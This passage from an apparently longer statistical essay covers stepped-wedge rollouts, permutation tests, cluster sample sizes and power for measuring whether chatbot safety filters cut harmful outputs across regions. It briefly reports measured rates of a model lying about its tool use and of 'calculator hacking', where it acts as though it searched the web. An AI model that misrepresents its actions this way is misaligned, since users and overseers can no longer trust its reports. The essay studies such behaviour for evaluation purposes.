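Comparing regions within the same week avoids the trend. In week 2, region A can be compared with B, C and D; in week 3, A and B with C and D; and in week 4, A, B and C with D. Weeks 1 and 5 allow no comparison because all four regions are in the same state. Statisticians call these comparisons vertical, and comparisons of one region with itself over time horizontal. *An Integrated eDiagnosis Approach (IeDA) versus standard IMCI* used the vertical method in a trial of an electronic diagnosis tool in Burkina Faso. It treated each step as a small parallel trial of districts, averaged the results with weights that favour evenly split steps, and ran a permutation test on the average. Under the same weighting rule, the three usable weeks in the table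 get weights of 30%, 40% and 30%. Their differences are −7.7, −3 and −7.7, and the weighted average is −5.8.

The error of 0.8 occurs because the regions that started early happened to differ from those that started late. Subtracting each region's week-1 rate first adds a horizontal comparison to the vertical one and gives exactly −5 in all three weeks.

### More possible orders

If n₁ regions start on the first date, n₂ on the second and so on, the number of assignments is

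N! / (n₁! × n₂! × …).

| Regions | Two equal waves | Minimum p, one-sided | More waves | Assignments | Minimum p, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 assignments | 0.167 | one at a time | 24 | 0.042 |
| 6 | 20 assignments | 0.05 | three waves of two | 90 | 0.011 |
| 8 | 70 assignments | 0.014 | four waves of two | 2,520 | 0.0004 |

With four regions, a p-value below 0.05 is possible only if the start dates are staggered. No single split of seven regions can reach a two-sided p-value of 0.05, but waves of two, two and three give 210 possible assignments. The developer gets the full count only if the analysis covers every wave. If eight regions start in four waves of two, an analysis after the first wave has only 28 assignments to compare, because the data can't yet depend on which regions come second, third or fourth.

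The smallest possible two-sided p-value need not be double the smallest one-sided p-value. Every even split into two waves has a reverse that gives the same difference with the opposite sign, but a staggered order usually doesn't. Reversing A, B, C, D to D, C, B, A changes both the groups and the weeks in which the analyst compares them. In the table, after subtracting the week-1 rates, the actual order gives −5, the reverse order gives +3, and every other order gives a difference between −3 and +3. Counting by absolute value, as Kennedy-Shaffer and colleagues do, gives a two-sided p-value of 1/24, or 0.042, while doubling the one-sided p-value gives 0.083.

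It is much easier to lower the minimum p-value than to gain power. Many of the added orders are nearly the same as the actual one. Swapping A and B, for example, changes the filter status of only 2 of the 20 numbers in the table, their week-2 entries. The vertical comparison can reach its minimum p-value only if A is below B in week 2, B is below C in week 3 and C is below D in week 4. But in week 3, B is at 37 with the filter and C is at 34 without it, because C's rate started lower. Four of the 24 orders give a reduction of at least 5.8, so the p-value is 0.17. Subtracting the week-1 rates lowers it to 0.042 with the same filter and 24 orders.

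A trial can have millions of possible start orders and still be unable to detect a small effect. *Randomization inference for stepped-wedge designs with noncompliance* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed a trial in which 11 hospitals switched, one at a time, to ordering palliative care by default for seriously ill patients. The trial had around 24,000 patients, and the hospitals could have switched in about 40 million different orders, so an extremely small p-value was possible in principle. But the effect was too small to detect. The original analysis put the change in length of stay at about −0.5%, with a 95% interval from roughly −3.5% to +2.6%. Doctors could also override the default, and 43.9% of patients with the default order got a consultation, compared with 16.6% of those without it.

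### The standard model

Most analysts fit a regression model to the whole grid instead of choosing comparisons by hand. The usual starting point is a model that Hussey and Hughes published in 2007. For response k in region i and week j, it is

Yᵢⱼₖ = μ + βⱼ + δXᵢⱼ + αᵢ + εᵢⱼₖ.

Here Y is the outcome, for example 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, and μ is the average in week 1 without the measure. βⱼ is the change since week 1 that all regions share, so it accounts for the trend. X is 1 if the region has the measure that week and 0 if not, and δ is the effect of the measure. αᵢ is the region's lasting deviation from the average, which the model assumes comes from a normal distribution, and ε is the remaining noise. Economists often treat the αᵢ as fixed unknowns, which makes the model a two-way fixed effects regression. For the table above, that version gives δ = −5 exactly.

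It does so because the invented numbers satisfy its assumptions that all regions share one trend and that the filter's effect is constant from the first week. With few regions, the standard errors are also a problem. *Minimum number of clusters and comparison of analysis methods* reports simulations of stepped-wedge trials with yes-or-no outcomes and few clusters, in which none of the common methods was both unbiased and able to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%. A developer can avoid this problem by using the model's δ as the statistic in a permutation test.

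### Effects that build up or fade

The permutation test doesn't correct the estimate if a measure's effect changes over time. An output filter probably works from the first hour, but users may find ways around it within weeks. Suspending repeat offenders' accounts may have little effect at first and more as suspensions accumulate.

Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, worked out what the Hussey and Hughes model estimates in such cases. The model's δ is on average a weighted sum of the effects in the first, second, third and later weeks after the start. The weights add up to one, but some are negative. They depend on the number of start dates and on φ, the share of the variance in a region's weekly average that comes from lasting differences between regions. With four start dates and φ = 0.5, their formula gives weights of 0.9, 0.3,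 −0.05 and −0.15. Large regions have little sampling noise, so φ can be close to 1. If regions' lasting rates have a mean of 30 per 100,000 and a standard deviation of 6, and each region has a million responses a week, φ is about 0.92, provided that nothing else makes individual regions fluctuate. At φ = 1 the weights are 1.0, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. These weights have the following consequences for some invented effects.

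| Change in the rate, weeks 1 to 4 after the start | True average | What the model estimates |
|---|---|---|
| −5, −5, −5, −5 (constant) | −5 | −5 |
| −2.5, −5, −7.5, −10 (growing) | −6.25 | −1.25 |
| 0, 0, −10, −10 (delayed) | −5 | +3 |
| −10, −5, 0, 0 (fading) | −3.75 | −11.5 |

In the delayed case, a measure that never harms anyone seems to raise the rate of harmful outputs. In the fading case, the estimate is larger than the effect in any single week, and the measure has stopped working by the time the developer reads the result. This overestimate is probably the worse error for a safety decision.

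The negative weights arise because the model uses regions that already have the measure as controls for regions that are just getting it. In the example with the growing effect, region D gets the measure in week 5, the last step in the grid, and its rate falls by 2.5. Over the same week the effect in A, B and C also grows by 2.5. Compared with them, D hasn't changed, so the measure appears to do nothing, and the model includes that comparison in its estimate. Comparing D with a region still waiting for the measure would have shown the fall of 2.5.

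One remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each week since the start and then average them. Kenny and colleagues call this average the time-averaged treatment effect. With four regions and five weeks, this means fitting 12 unknowns to 20 weekly rates, and the estimate for the fourth week after the start depends on region A alone, at a time when no region is still waiting. The developer can also leave more time between start dates, or ignore the first days after each switch if the effect takes that long to settle. *A Framework for Parametric Time-Varying Treatment Effects* (2026) recommends assuming a particular shape for the effect over time when planning the trial, but not when analysing it.

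### Estimators for a random start order

A lottery also lets the analyst use early data more efficiently than ordinary difference-in-differences does. Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, start with two groups and two periods, and consider estimates of the form

(difference after the start) − β × (difference before the start).

The estimate is the difference between the two groups after the first group starts, minus β times their difference before it. With β = 0 this is a simple comparison of the two groups, and with β = 1 it is difference-in-differences. Because the start dates are random, the earlier difference is zero on average, so every β gives an unbiased estimate and the analyst can choose the most precise one. Suppose a region's rate varies equally in both periods and half of its early deviation carries over into the later one. Then β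 = 0 and β = 1 are equally precise, and β = 0.5 has a variance a quarter smaller than either. Roth and Sant'Anna extend this to any number of start dates and estimate the best weights from the data. In a rollout of police training, their standard errors were 1.4 to 8.4 times smaller than those from an earlier difference-in-differences method.

Their theory requires many units on each start date. To estimate the weights, the analyst must measure how much units with the same start date vary, which is impossible with only one region per date. A developer with eight regions could instead set β in advance, using last year's logs to see how much of a region's deviation persists from one month to the next. That keeps the estimate unbiased and the permutation test exact.

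Randomising the start dates doesn't ensure that the average effect being estimated is a useful one. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (Athey and Imbens, 2018) shows that with random start dates the standard difference-in-differences estimator is unbiased for a particular weighted average of the effects, and that the usual variance formula errs on the side of overstating uncertainty. But Roth and Sant'Anna point out that some of those weights may be negative, for the reason just described. Their method lets the analyst first choose which average to estimate, such as the mean effect one month after the start, and then builds the estimate from comparisons relevant to it.

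The p-value comes from repeatedly shuffling the start dates among the units and recalculating the estimate divided by its standard error each time. This test is exact for the sharp null hypothesis and, with many units, approximately valid for an average effect of zero. The test requires that a region's start date has no effect before that date. If a local team stops updating its old blocklist because the new filter is due next week, the rate rises just before the switch and the filter looks better than it is.

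### Experiments on a handful of cases

Researchers in special education have long worked with even fewer units. In a multiple-baseline experiment, they measure a few pupils repeatedly and start the teaching method at a different session for each. They never withdraw the method to create a control period, because a child who has learned to read can't unlearn it. In a randomised version, they choose each pupil's starting session at random.

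*Design-based effect sizes and their synthesis in randomized multiple-baseline experiments* (Chen and Liang, 2026) examines how to estimate the size of the effect from such data. The common measure is the pupil's mean score after the teaching starts minus the mean score before. If the pupil would have improved steadily anyway, this measure is too high by half the improvement per session times the total number of sessions, whichever starting session the lottery picks. For example, a pupil who gains 0.1 points a session over 20 sessions would show a measured effect of 1 point without any teaching.

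Their alternative uses only the sessions in which chance decided whether the pupil had started. Suppose there are eight sessions and the start is equally likely to fall on session 3, 4, 5 or 6. The pupil then has a 25% chance of having started by session 3, 50% by session 4 and 75% by session 5. The analyst divides the score from each of these three sessions by the probability of the pupil's status (started or not) in that session, counts scores from the start onward as positive and earlier scores as negative, and averages the results. In their example, the scores are 2, 3, 2, 6, 7, 6, 8 and 7, and the start falls on session 4. Subtracting the mean of the first two sessions, 2.5, from each score reduces the noise and gives an estimate of (0.5/0.75 + 3.5/0.5 + 4.5/0.75)/3 = 4.56.

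Chen and Liang tested several versions in simulations with 24 cases and a true effect averaging 2. When all cases shifted by 1.5 halfway through for an unrelated reason, the before-and-after measure was too high by 1.26, and a regression with a straight-line trend by 0.38. Their own estimators were off by at most 0.03, but the estimates scattered about three to five times as widely as those of the before-and-after measure, which is a serious drawback with only four regions. Their estimators also compare each case only with itself. Chen and Liang leave for future work an estimator that also uses the cases still waiting to start.

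A reanalysis of a writing study with four pupils shows how the p-value depends on the way start dates were randomised. Each pupil could start at any of five sessions. If the researchers drew a session separately for each pupil, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible assignments, and the p-value is 0.013. But two pupils started at session 6 and two at session 8, so the researchers may have drawn one session for each pair. In that case there are only 25 possible assignments, and the p-value is 0.08.

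A developer could draw each region's start date separately at random. Four regions with five possible weeks would have 625 possible assignments, instead of the 24 ways to order four regions. But in about four draws out of five, at least two regions would start in the same week, which may be more than the engineers can handle. Occasionally all four would start together, leaving no region for comparison.

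### Eight regions, staggered or split in half

Suppose a developer has eight regions and five weeks for a trial. It can turn on the filter in two more regions each week from week 2, or turn it on in four regions in week 2 and withhold it from the other four until the trial ends. The Hussey and Hughes model implies the following standard errors, as multiples of the standard deviation of one region's weekly noise.

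| Design | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four waves of two, from week 2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Four against four, from week 2 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Four against four, from week 3 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

The parallel design is better if regions hardly differ in their lasting rates, because it has four regions on each side in every week after the start. If they differ a lot, the stepped wedge gains from observing every region before and after it switches. *Sample size calculation for a stepped wedge trial* recounts a similar argument from critics of early claims for the design, who replied that it helps only when the intracluster correlation is high. At φ = 0.5, the stepped wedge has 36 times as many possible assignments as the parallel design, but its standard error is only 10% smaller, and moving the parallel start to week 3 halves that advantage.

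The table also assumes that the effect is constant from the first week. Without that assumption, the stepped wedge loses much of its advantage at high φ, since part of it comes from using treated regions as controls. The parallel design can still compare four regions that have had the filter for four weeks with four that have never had it. In the stepped wedge, the developer can compare treated regions with waiting ones for at most three weeks of exposure, and at that point there are only two regions in each group. So the parallel design is better for finding out whether users learn to get round a filter.

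A developer can also choose a design between an even split and a fully staggered rollout, such as using three waves or holding the last wave back for an extra month. Hemming, Lilford and Girling (2014), in *Stepped-wedge cluster randomised controlled trials*, treat a parallel trial with baseline measurements as a special case of an incomplete stepped wedge. With eight regions and enough capacity to start four at once, an even split with two or more weeks of baseline data is usually the safer choice. With four or five regions, an even split can't produce a p-value as low as 0.05, so a developer that wants one has to stagger the starts.

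## How large must an effect be to show up in a few regions?

A design that can produce a small p-value is more likely to do so when the effect is large compared with the differences that would exist between regions anyway.

### Why more traffic stops helping

Suppose a chatbot averages 35 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns, a little below the rate that Williams and colleagues measured for hate in GPT-5.4's traffic. True rates vary by region because languages, laws and users differ. Between-cluster variation, or k, is the standard deviation of the regions' true rates divided by their mean. If k = 0.25, the standard deviation is 8.75 per 100,000, and about two thirds of regions have true rates between 26 and 44.

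A region's observed rate differs from the overall average partly because its true rate is different, and partly because any month's turns are only a sample. The two deviations are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. If p is the average rate and m the number of turns in the region, the variance of the observed rate is approximately

k²p² + p(1 − p)/m.

Only the second term, the sampling noise, shrinks as traffic grows.

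The intracluster correlation, ρ, expresses the same thing as a share. A single turn is either harmful or not, so its variance is p(1 − p), and a share ρ of that lies between regions. Averaging over m turns divides only the remaining share, 1 − ρ, by m. The variance of the observed rate is therefore ρp(1 − p) + (1 − ρ)p(1 − p)/m, which equals

[p(1 − p)/m] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The second bracket is the design effect. Trial planners multiply the sample size of an individually randomised trial by the design effect to get the sample size of a cluster trial, as *An imbalance in cluster sizes does not lead to notable loss* explains. Dividing m by the design effect gives the number of independent turns that would provide as much information as one region's m turns. This number stays below 1/ρ however large m becomes.

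The table applies this to a rate of 35 per 100,000 and k = 0.25. Both standard deviations are per 100,000 turns.

| Turns in the region | Standard deviation from sampling alone | Standard deviation of the observed rate | Design effect | Worth in independent turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18.7 | 20.7 | 1.2 | 8,200 |
| 100,000 | 5.9 | 10.6 | 3.2 | 31,400 |
| 1 million | 1.9 | 8.9 | 23 | 43,700 |
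| 10 million | 0.6 | 8.8 | 220 | 45,500 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 8.75 | no limit | 45,700 |

Increasing the number of turns per region from one million to ten million reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%. Each region provides at most as much information as 45,700 independent turns, which would contain about 16 harmful outputs. For rare outcomes, this number of harmful outputs is about 1/k², whatever the rate. So eight regions with hundreds of millions of conversations provide about as much information as an experiment that randomises individual turns, with 64 harmful outputs expected in each group.

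In this example ρ is only about 0.00002, compared with the values of up to 0.1 that are common in medical research, but a developer that ignored clustering for this reason would be making a serious mistake. Because ρ equals k²p/(1 − p), it gets smaller as the outcome gets rarer, even if the regions differ just as much in relative terms. *Characterisation of between-cluster heterogeneity in malaria cluster randomised trials* (Biggs, Challenger and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in data from 24 trials. In surveys where less than 10% of people had malaria, k was often above 0.7 although the intracluster correlation was close to zero.

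Because of the ceiling, a region with 100 million turns should get only about 5% more weight than one with a million, so a simple average of the regions' rates loses almost no precision. Weighting by traffic would let one or two huge markets determine the result.

*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a quick feasibility check based on the ceiling. The planner calculates how many individuals per group an individually randomised trial would need, then multiplies that number by ρ. If the result exceeds the number of clusters per group, the trial can't reach the intended power, however large the clusters are.

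Hemming and colleagues give the example of a trial of support workers for breastfeeding mothers, with 20 midwifery teams per group. The trial aimed to detect an increase from 40% to 50%, which would take 385 women per group if women were randomised individually. If ρ is 0.005, multiplying it by 385 gives 1.9, and 22 women per team are enough. If ρ is 0.07, the product is 27, which is more than the number of teams, so 20 teams can't detect the increase however many women they recruit. Estimates of ρ from earlier studies spanned this range. Hemming and colleagues warn against choosing a lower value just to make a trial look feasible.

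For the chatbot, detecting a 20% reduction would take about a million independent turns per group. Multiplying that number by ρ gives 22 regions per group, so four are far too few.

### How many regions the standard formula gives

Hayes and Bennett published the usual formula for the number of clusters in 1999. For rates, it is

c = 1 + (z₁ + z₂)² × [(λ₀ + λ₁)/y + k²(λ₀² + λ₁²)] / (λ₀ − λ₁)².

Here c is the number of regions per group, λ₀ the rate without the measure, λ₁ the rate with it, and y the number of turns per region. For a two-sided 5% test, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power z₂ is 0.84. With unlimited traffic, the term with y disappears. If r is the share of harmful outputs that remains, the formula becomes

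c = 1 + 7.85 × k² × (1 + r²)/(1 − r)².

For a filter that halves the rate, (1 + r²)/(1 − r)² = 1.25/0.25 = 5. With k = 0.25, c = 1 + 7.85 × 0.0625 × 5 = 3.5, so the developer needs 4 regions per group. The table gives results for other values, rounded up.

| Between-cluster variation (k) | 20% reduction | 30% reduction | 50% reduction | 80% reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
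| 0.25 | 22 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 82 | 34 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 262 | 107 | 33 | 12 |

Doubling k roughly quadruples the number of regions needed. Traffic matters much less. With a million turns per region and a rate of 35 per 100,000, detecting a 20% reduction at k = 0.25 takes 23 regions per group instead of 22. The entries of 2 and 3 are too small for an exact two-sided test at the 5% level, which can't reject the null hypothesis with so few regions.

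The same thing happens in health research. *Alternative community-led intervention to improve uptake of cataract surgery services* describes a planned trial in Tanzania, where the average ward has about 1,420 adults over 50. With k = 0.4, its planners calculated that they needed 39 wards per group to detect a 30% increase in attendance at screening. Without the term for sampling noise, the formula gives 38.5, which also rounds up to 39, so larger wards wouldn't have reduced the number needed.

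### What value of k to expect

There seems to be no published k for harmful outputs by region, and values from medicine vary widely. *Effectiveness of a nutrition education package in improving feeding practices* cites 0.25 or less as typical of health and nutrition studies. In the malaria trials that Biggs and colleagues analysed, the median k was 0.46 for prevalence (the share of people infected at one time) and 0.91 for incidence (the rate of new cases). They suggest that incidence varies more partly because it has no upper limit, so a few clusters can have extremely high rates.

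Malaria also varies more between places as it becomes rarer. The model that Biggs and colleagues fitted predicts k = 0.26 when 60% of people are infected and k = 0.60 when 20% are. Harmful outputs are far rarer than that, but their k isn't necessarily large. As malaria declines, it becomes concentrated around the remaining mosquito breeding sites, whereas people try to misuse chatbots everywhere. A new jailbreak that spreads in one language could still concentrate harmful outputs in the regions where people speak that language.

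Planners tend to underestimate k. Biggs and colleagues compared the k that trials had assumed with the k in their control groups, and found that 29 of 40 values for prevalence and 11 of 19 for incidence were higher than planned. About half of the trials had less than 80% power from the start. *Outdoor attractive targeted sugar bait Phase III trials for malaria control* reports on three more recent trials, all planned with a k of 0.40. This was about right in Mali and Zambia, but k was about 0.75 in Kenya, which multiplies the between-cluster part of the formula by 3.5.

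Unlike these researchers, a developer already has each region's past rates in its logs. It can estimate k by subtracting the variance expected from sampling from the variance of the observed rates, taking the square root of the result and dividing by the mean. Suppose eight regions had rates of 18, 21, 24, 25, 27, 30, 33 and 36 per 100,000 turns last month, with a million turns each. The mean is 26.75 and the variance is 36.5. Subtracting the 2.7 expected from sampling leaves 33.8, so k is √33.8/26.75, or about 0.22.

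This estimate is very uncertain. If the regions' rates follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for k runs from about 0.14 to 0.46. According to the formula, detecting a halving could then take from 2 to 10 regions per group. The developer should calculate the number of regions for several plausible values of k, including high ones. It can also use data from before the launch to adjust for some of the lasting differences between regions, which lowers the k that matters for the comparison.

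Other safety measures can raise k during the rollout. *Combining statistical and dynamical modelling* (Challenger, Biggs and colleagues, 2026) simulated a trial of mosquito nets in which young children in half of the clusters also received preventive malaria drugs. The two trial groups contained equal numbers of these clusters, so the comparison was fair, but infection among young children varied so much between clusters that power fell sharply. Adjusting the analysis for the drugs helped, though power stayed below 80% for most of the trial. Measuring infection in children aged 5 to 15, who didn't get the drugs, avoided the problem. A developer would face a similar problem if half of its regions already had an age check that affected the same kind of harmful output.

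### The exact power of four regions against four

The Hayes and Bennett formula is an approximation, but for eight regions we can calculate the power of the exact test directly. The only possible two-sided p-value below 0.05 is 2/70, so the test rejects the null hypothesis only if the regions with the filter all have lower rates than the regions without it, or all have higher rates.

Suppose the regions' rates follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation in both groups, traffic is unlimited, and the filter lowers the rate by δ standard deviations. The probability of rejection is

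∫ 4φ(x) [1 − Φ(x)]³ [Φ(x + δ)]⁴ dx

plus the same integral with −δ in place of δ. Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution function. The variable x is the lowest rate among the four regions without the filter, measured in standard deviations from their mean. The part before the last bracket is the probability density of that lowest rate, and the last bracket is the probability that all four regions with the filter are below it. The second integral covers rejections in the wrong direction, and it is negligible unless δ is small. Hagemann proves a more general version, which allows unequal spreads and gives a lower bound on the power of tests that can also reject with some overlap.

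The percentages below are new calculations from this integral, not published figures.

| Effect in between-region standard deviations | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 3% | 14% | 29% | 49% | 68% | 83% | 92% |

The minimum detectable effect at 80% power is about 2.9 standard deviations. With a mean of 35 per 100,000 and k = 0.25, that is a reduction of 25 per 100,000, or 72%. If a filter lowered the rate in every region by half the mean, or two standard deviations, the test would miss the effect about half the time.

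The test has more power if the filter removes the same share of harmful outputs in every region, because the regions with high rates then improve the most and the treated group becomes more uniform. The power is easiest to calculate from the logarithms of the rates, since removing an equal share lowers every logarithm by the same amount. Rejection depends only on the order of the eight regions, which taking logarithms doesn't change, so the same integral applies. If the logarithms follow a bell curve and k = 0.25, halving the rate is an effect of 2.8 standard deviations, the power is 78%, and the minimum detectable reduction is 51%. At k = 0.5, the minimum detectable reduction is 74%, and the power to detect a halving is only 28%.

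### Why the formula is optimistic for eight regions

If the effect is two standard deviations and the spread is equal in both groups, a trial with four regions per group has a power of 69% according to the Hayes and Bennett formula, but 49% with the exact test.

A small part of the gap exists because the formula uses the normal distribution's cut-off of 1.96. An analyst with eight regions has to estimate the spread from the same eight numbers and allow for the error in that estimate, usually with a t-test, which compares the two groups' means using a distribution with wider tails. For eight regions, the t-test's cut-off is 2.45. Hayes and Bennett add 1 to the number of clusters, which makes up for most of this difference, and the t-test's actual power is 66%.

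The rest of the gap arises because the exact test can produce only certain p-values. It can't reject at 4/70 (5.7%), so its actual false-alarm rate is 2.9% instead of 5%. A t-test with the same false-alarm rate would have a power of about 53%, hardly more than the exact test's 49%.

A developer could use a t-test instead, but would have to assume that the regions' rates follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. In the earlier example with six regions, the exact two-sided p-value was 0.10. A t-test on the same numbers gives 0.034, so the result is significant only if the developer makes that assumption.

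The assumption may be tolerable. *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome* (Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues, 2022) simulated trials with as few as eight clusters, some with skewed differences between clusters. A t-test that gave all clusters equal weight had a false-alarm rate close to 5% in almost all scenarios. But the simulated outcomes occurred in 10% or 30% of people without the intervention, and the paper recommends this kind of analysis for very skewed data without having tested extreme cases. If one of eight regions has five times the rate of the others, a developer has good reason to prefer the exact test.

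Adding two regions would help more than changing the test. With five regions in each group, the exact test can reject at 12/252, or 4.8%, so the gaps between its possible p-values reduce its power very little. The t-test's power to detect an effect of two standard deviations rises to 79%, and the exact test's power should be close to that. With eight regions, a one-sided test chosen in advance also helps because it can reject at 3/70, which allows for one region being slightly out of order.

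### Published minimum numbers of clusters

The UK's Medical Research Council advises against cluster trials with fewer than five clusters per group, according to Hemming and colleagues. They call such trials controversial because randomising so few clusters risks bias and makes normal approximations questionable. An exact two-sided test at the 5% level needs four clusters per group, and Hagemann's bounds require six for the average effect.

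Other recommended minimums are much higher because they are for regression models that rely on large samples. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* found that two common kinds of model gave too many false alarms without a correction, even with 70 clusters. With suitable corrections, the false-alarm rate was right in every scenario. Watson and colleagues cite earlier work in which the bias in ordinary standard errors was likely to be present with seven clusters per group but minimal with 14 or more. A developer that uses an exact permutation test does not need these higher minimums to control false alarms.

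Stepped-wedge trials have their own guidance on the number of clusters, but researchers often can't follow it. *A multi-dimensional incomplete stepped-wedge trial design* recommends at least 18 clusters for a variant in which hospitals audit several standards at different times. *Applications and implementation considerations for stepped-wedge designs in sub-Saharan Africa* reviews such trials and finds that they most commonly had 6 to 10 clusters, and that two had only three.

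Meeting any of these minimums doesn't ensure enough power. A rollout with five regions per group satisfies the Medical Research Council's advice, but at k = 0.25 the Hayes and Bennett formula gives 22 regions per group as the number needed to detect a 20% reduction.

### Why significant results exaggerate the effect

Low power also means that significant results tend to overstate the effect. The difference in means is an unbiased estimate over all possible lotteries. But if the real effect is small, the four regions with the filter will all have lower rates than the other four mostly when the lottery happens to pick regions that would have had low rates anyway.

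The table, also a new calculation, shows the size of this exaggeration under the same bell-curve model as the power figures. It assumes four regions per group, a between-region standard deviation of 8.75 per 100,000 and unlimited traffic. The third column averages only the significant results that show a reduction.

| True reduction per 100,000 | Power | Average estimate when significant | Exaggeration |
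|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 5% | 14.3 | 3.3 times |
| 8.8 | 14% | 16.3 | 1.9 times |
| 17.5 | 49% | 21.1 | 1.2 times |
| 26.3 | 83% | 27.5 | 1.05 times |

If we average only the statistically significant estimates, a filter that actually prevents 4.4 harmful outputs per 100,000 looks almost as effective as one that prevents twice as many. That average mostly reflects how large a difference the design needs to reach significance. For the weaker filter, about one significant result in twenty wrongly suggests that the filter causes harm.

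This matters most when readers see only the significant results. If a company tests ten measures in small rollouts and publishes only the two significant results, both published estimates will probably be too large. Publishing every estimate removes that selection. A developer with a single significant result can compare it with what it considered plausible before the launch. If offline tests suggested that a filter would remove a fifth of harmful outputs and the rollout shows a reduction of half, the true reduction is probably less than half. A second rollout in other regions would give a fresh estimate, as long as the developer reports it whatever the result.

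## What can be learned when harmful events are rare or imperfectly detected?

Between August 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI sampled about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations while four models were in service. About 700,000 of them came from two weeks of GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues graded the last response in each conversation for 20 categories of misbehaviour. The table shows some of the rates for GPT-5.4 and roughly how many cases each implies in 700,000 responses.

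| Category | Rate per 100,000 turns | Cases in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 2,260 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 1,450 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 440 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 250 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 86 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 32 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 26 |

Calculator hacking is when the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI's simulation forecast a rate of 1.7, which was about 21 times too low. The team had finalised this forecast after the model's release but before looking at the live data. An error that large is a good reason to measure rates in live traffic. The sample left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who plan to misuse a chatbot may well prefer some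 of these options, so the true rates of deliberate misuse could be higher than those in the sample.

Serious incidents are much rarer than any of these categories. A region that averages one serious incident a quarter will have none in 37% of quarters.

### How many events a comparison needs

Suppose two groups of regions have equal traffic, and harmful events occur independently at a constant rate. The number of events in each group then follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If the filter does nothing, each event is equally likely to come from either group, like a coin toss. If the filter leaves a share r of events, the group with the filter produces a share q = r/(1 + r) of the total. The number of events needed in both groups together is approximately

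n = [z₁/2 + z₂√(q(1 − q))]² / (1/2 − q)²,

with z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84, as in the Hayes and Bennett formula. For a filter that halves the rate, q is 1/3 and n is about 70. For a 20% reduction, q is 0.444 and n is about 630.

At GPT-5.4's rate of calculator hacking, a developer would get 70 events by grading about 130,000 turns in each group. For self-harm, the developer would need to grade about 1.2 million turns per group. Both numbers are small compared with the traffic of a large chatbot. But suppose the events are serious incidents, and each of eight regions averages one a quarter without the filter. If the filter halved the rate in four regions, there would be six incidents a quarter in total, and collecting 70 would take almost three years. Detecting a 20% reduction would take about 22 years.

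These are best cases because they leave out between-cluster variation, which more traffic does not remove, and assume that events don't come in bursts. But one persistent user can produce dozens of harmful outputs in an evening, and a new jailbreak can produce thousands in a week. Counts then vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution (overdispersion).

Suppose that out of every ten offending users, nine get one harmful output each and one gets 20. The users who get 20 then account for 69% of all harmful outputs. If offending users appear independently, the variance of the total count is its mean multiplied by the ratio of the average squared number of outputs per user to the average number. That ratio is 40.9/2.9, or about 14. A developer that counts outputs therefore needs about 14 times as many to detect a halving as it would if outputs occurred independently, or about 960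 outputs from about 330 users. If the filter halves the number of offending users, a developer that counts users needs only about 70.

Counting offending users, however, can miss a large reduction in harmful outputs. If a filter cuts the heavy user's harmful outputs from 20 to two, the number of offending users stays the same. The developer could choose either the number of harmful outputs or the number of offending users as its main outcome before launch, and report the other beside it.

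Grading only a small random fraction of turns also helps, because the sample will rarely include more than one harmful output from the same user. If the developer grades 1% of turns, the variance in this example is only 1.13 times the mean. Williams and colleagues probably sampled a small enough fraction to justify the simple binomial error bars on their weekly rates. Rates from a complete log of one region's traffic would need wider error bars. The permutation test is valid in either case, but the bursts still reduce its power.

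### What zero incidents can show

A quarter without harmful events after a launch doesn't show that the risk is zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* gives the example of a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without monitors. None of the first 100 patients comes to harm in six months, which shows that the risk is low but not that it is zero.

If the risk per patient is p, the probability of no events among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ. This equals 0.05 when np, the expected number of events, is about 3. So after no events in n patients, the upper 95% limit for the risk is about 3/n, which is 3% for the hospital. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

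If four regions have the filter for a quarter without a serious incident, the upper limit is three incidents per four region-quarters, or 0.75 per region per quarter. If the regions used to average 0.25 incidents each per quarter, the developer would have expected only one incident without the filter, and has learned very little from seeing none. The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety staff, warns that using it to classify side effects can make some that nobody has observed look more frequent than they are.

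Finding no incidents in the treated regions is more informative if the waiting regions had incidents in the same period. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* explains that no events in the treated group and a moderate number in the control group are clear evidence of protection, even though the estimated risk ratio is zero and standard confidence intervals fail. Suppose there are six incidents, all in the waiting group. If the measure has no effect, incidents are independent and the groups have equal exposure, the chance of this is 1/64, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.031. A one-sided 95% confidence limit then puts the reduction in risk at 35% or more. With ten incidents in the waiting group and none in the treated group, the limit is 65%.

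But the lottery assigned regions, and six incidents in one region may have a single cause. With four regions in each group, the one-sided exact p-value depends on how many of the waiting regions had incidents.

| Waiting regions with at least one incident (none in the others) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35/70 = 0.50 |
| 2 | 15/70 = 0.21 |
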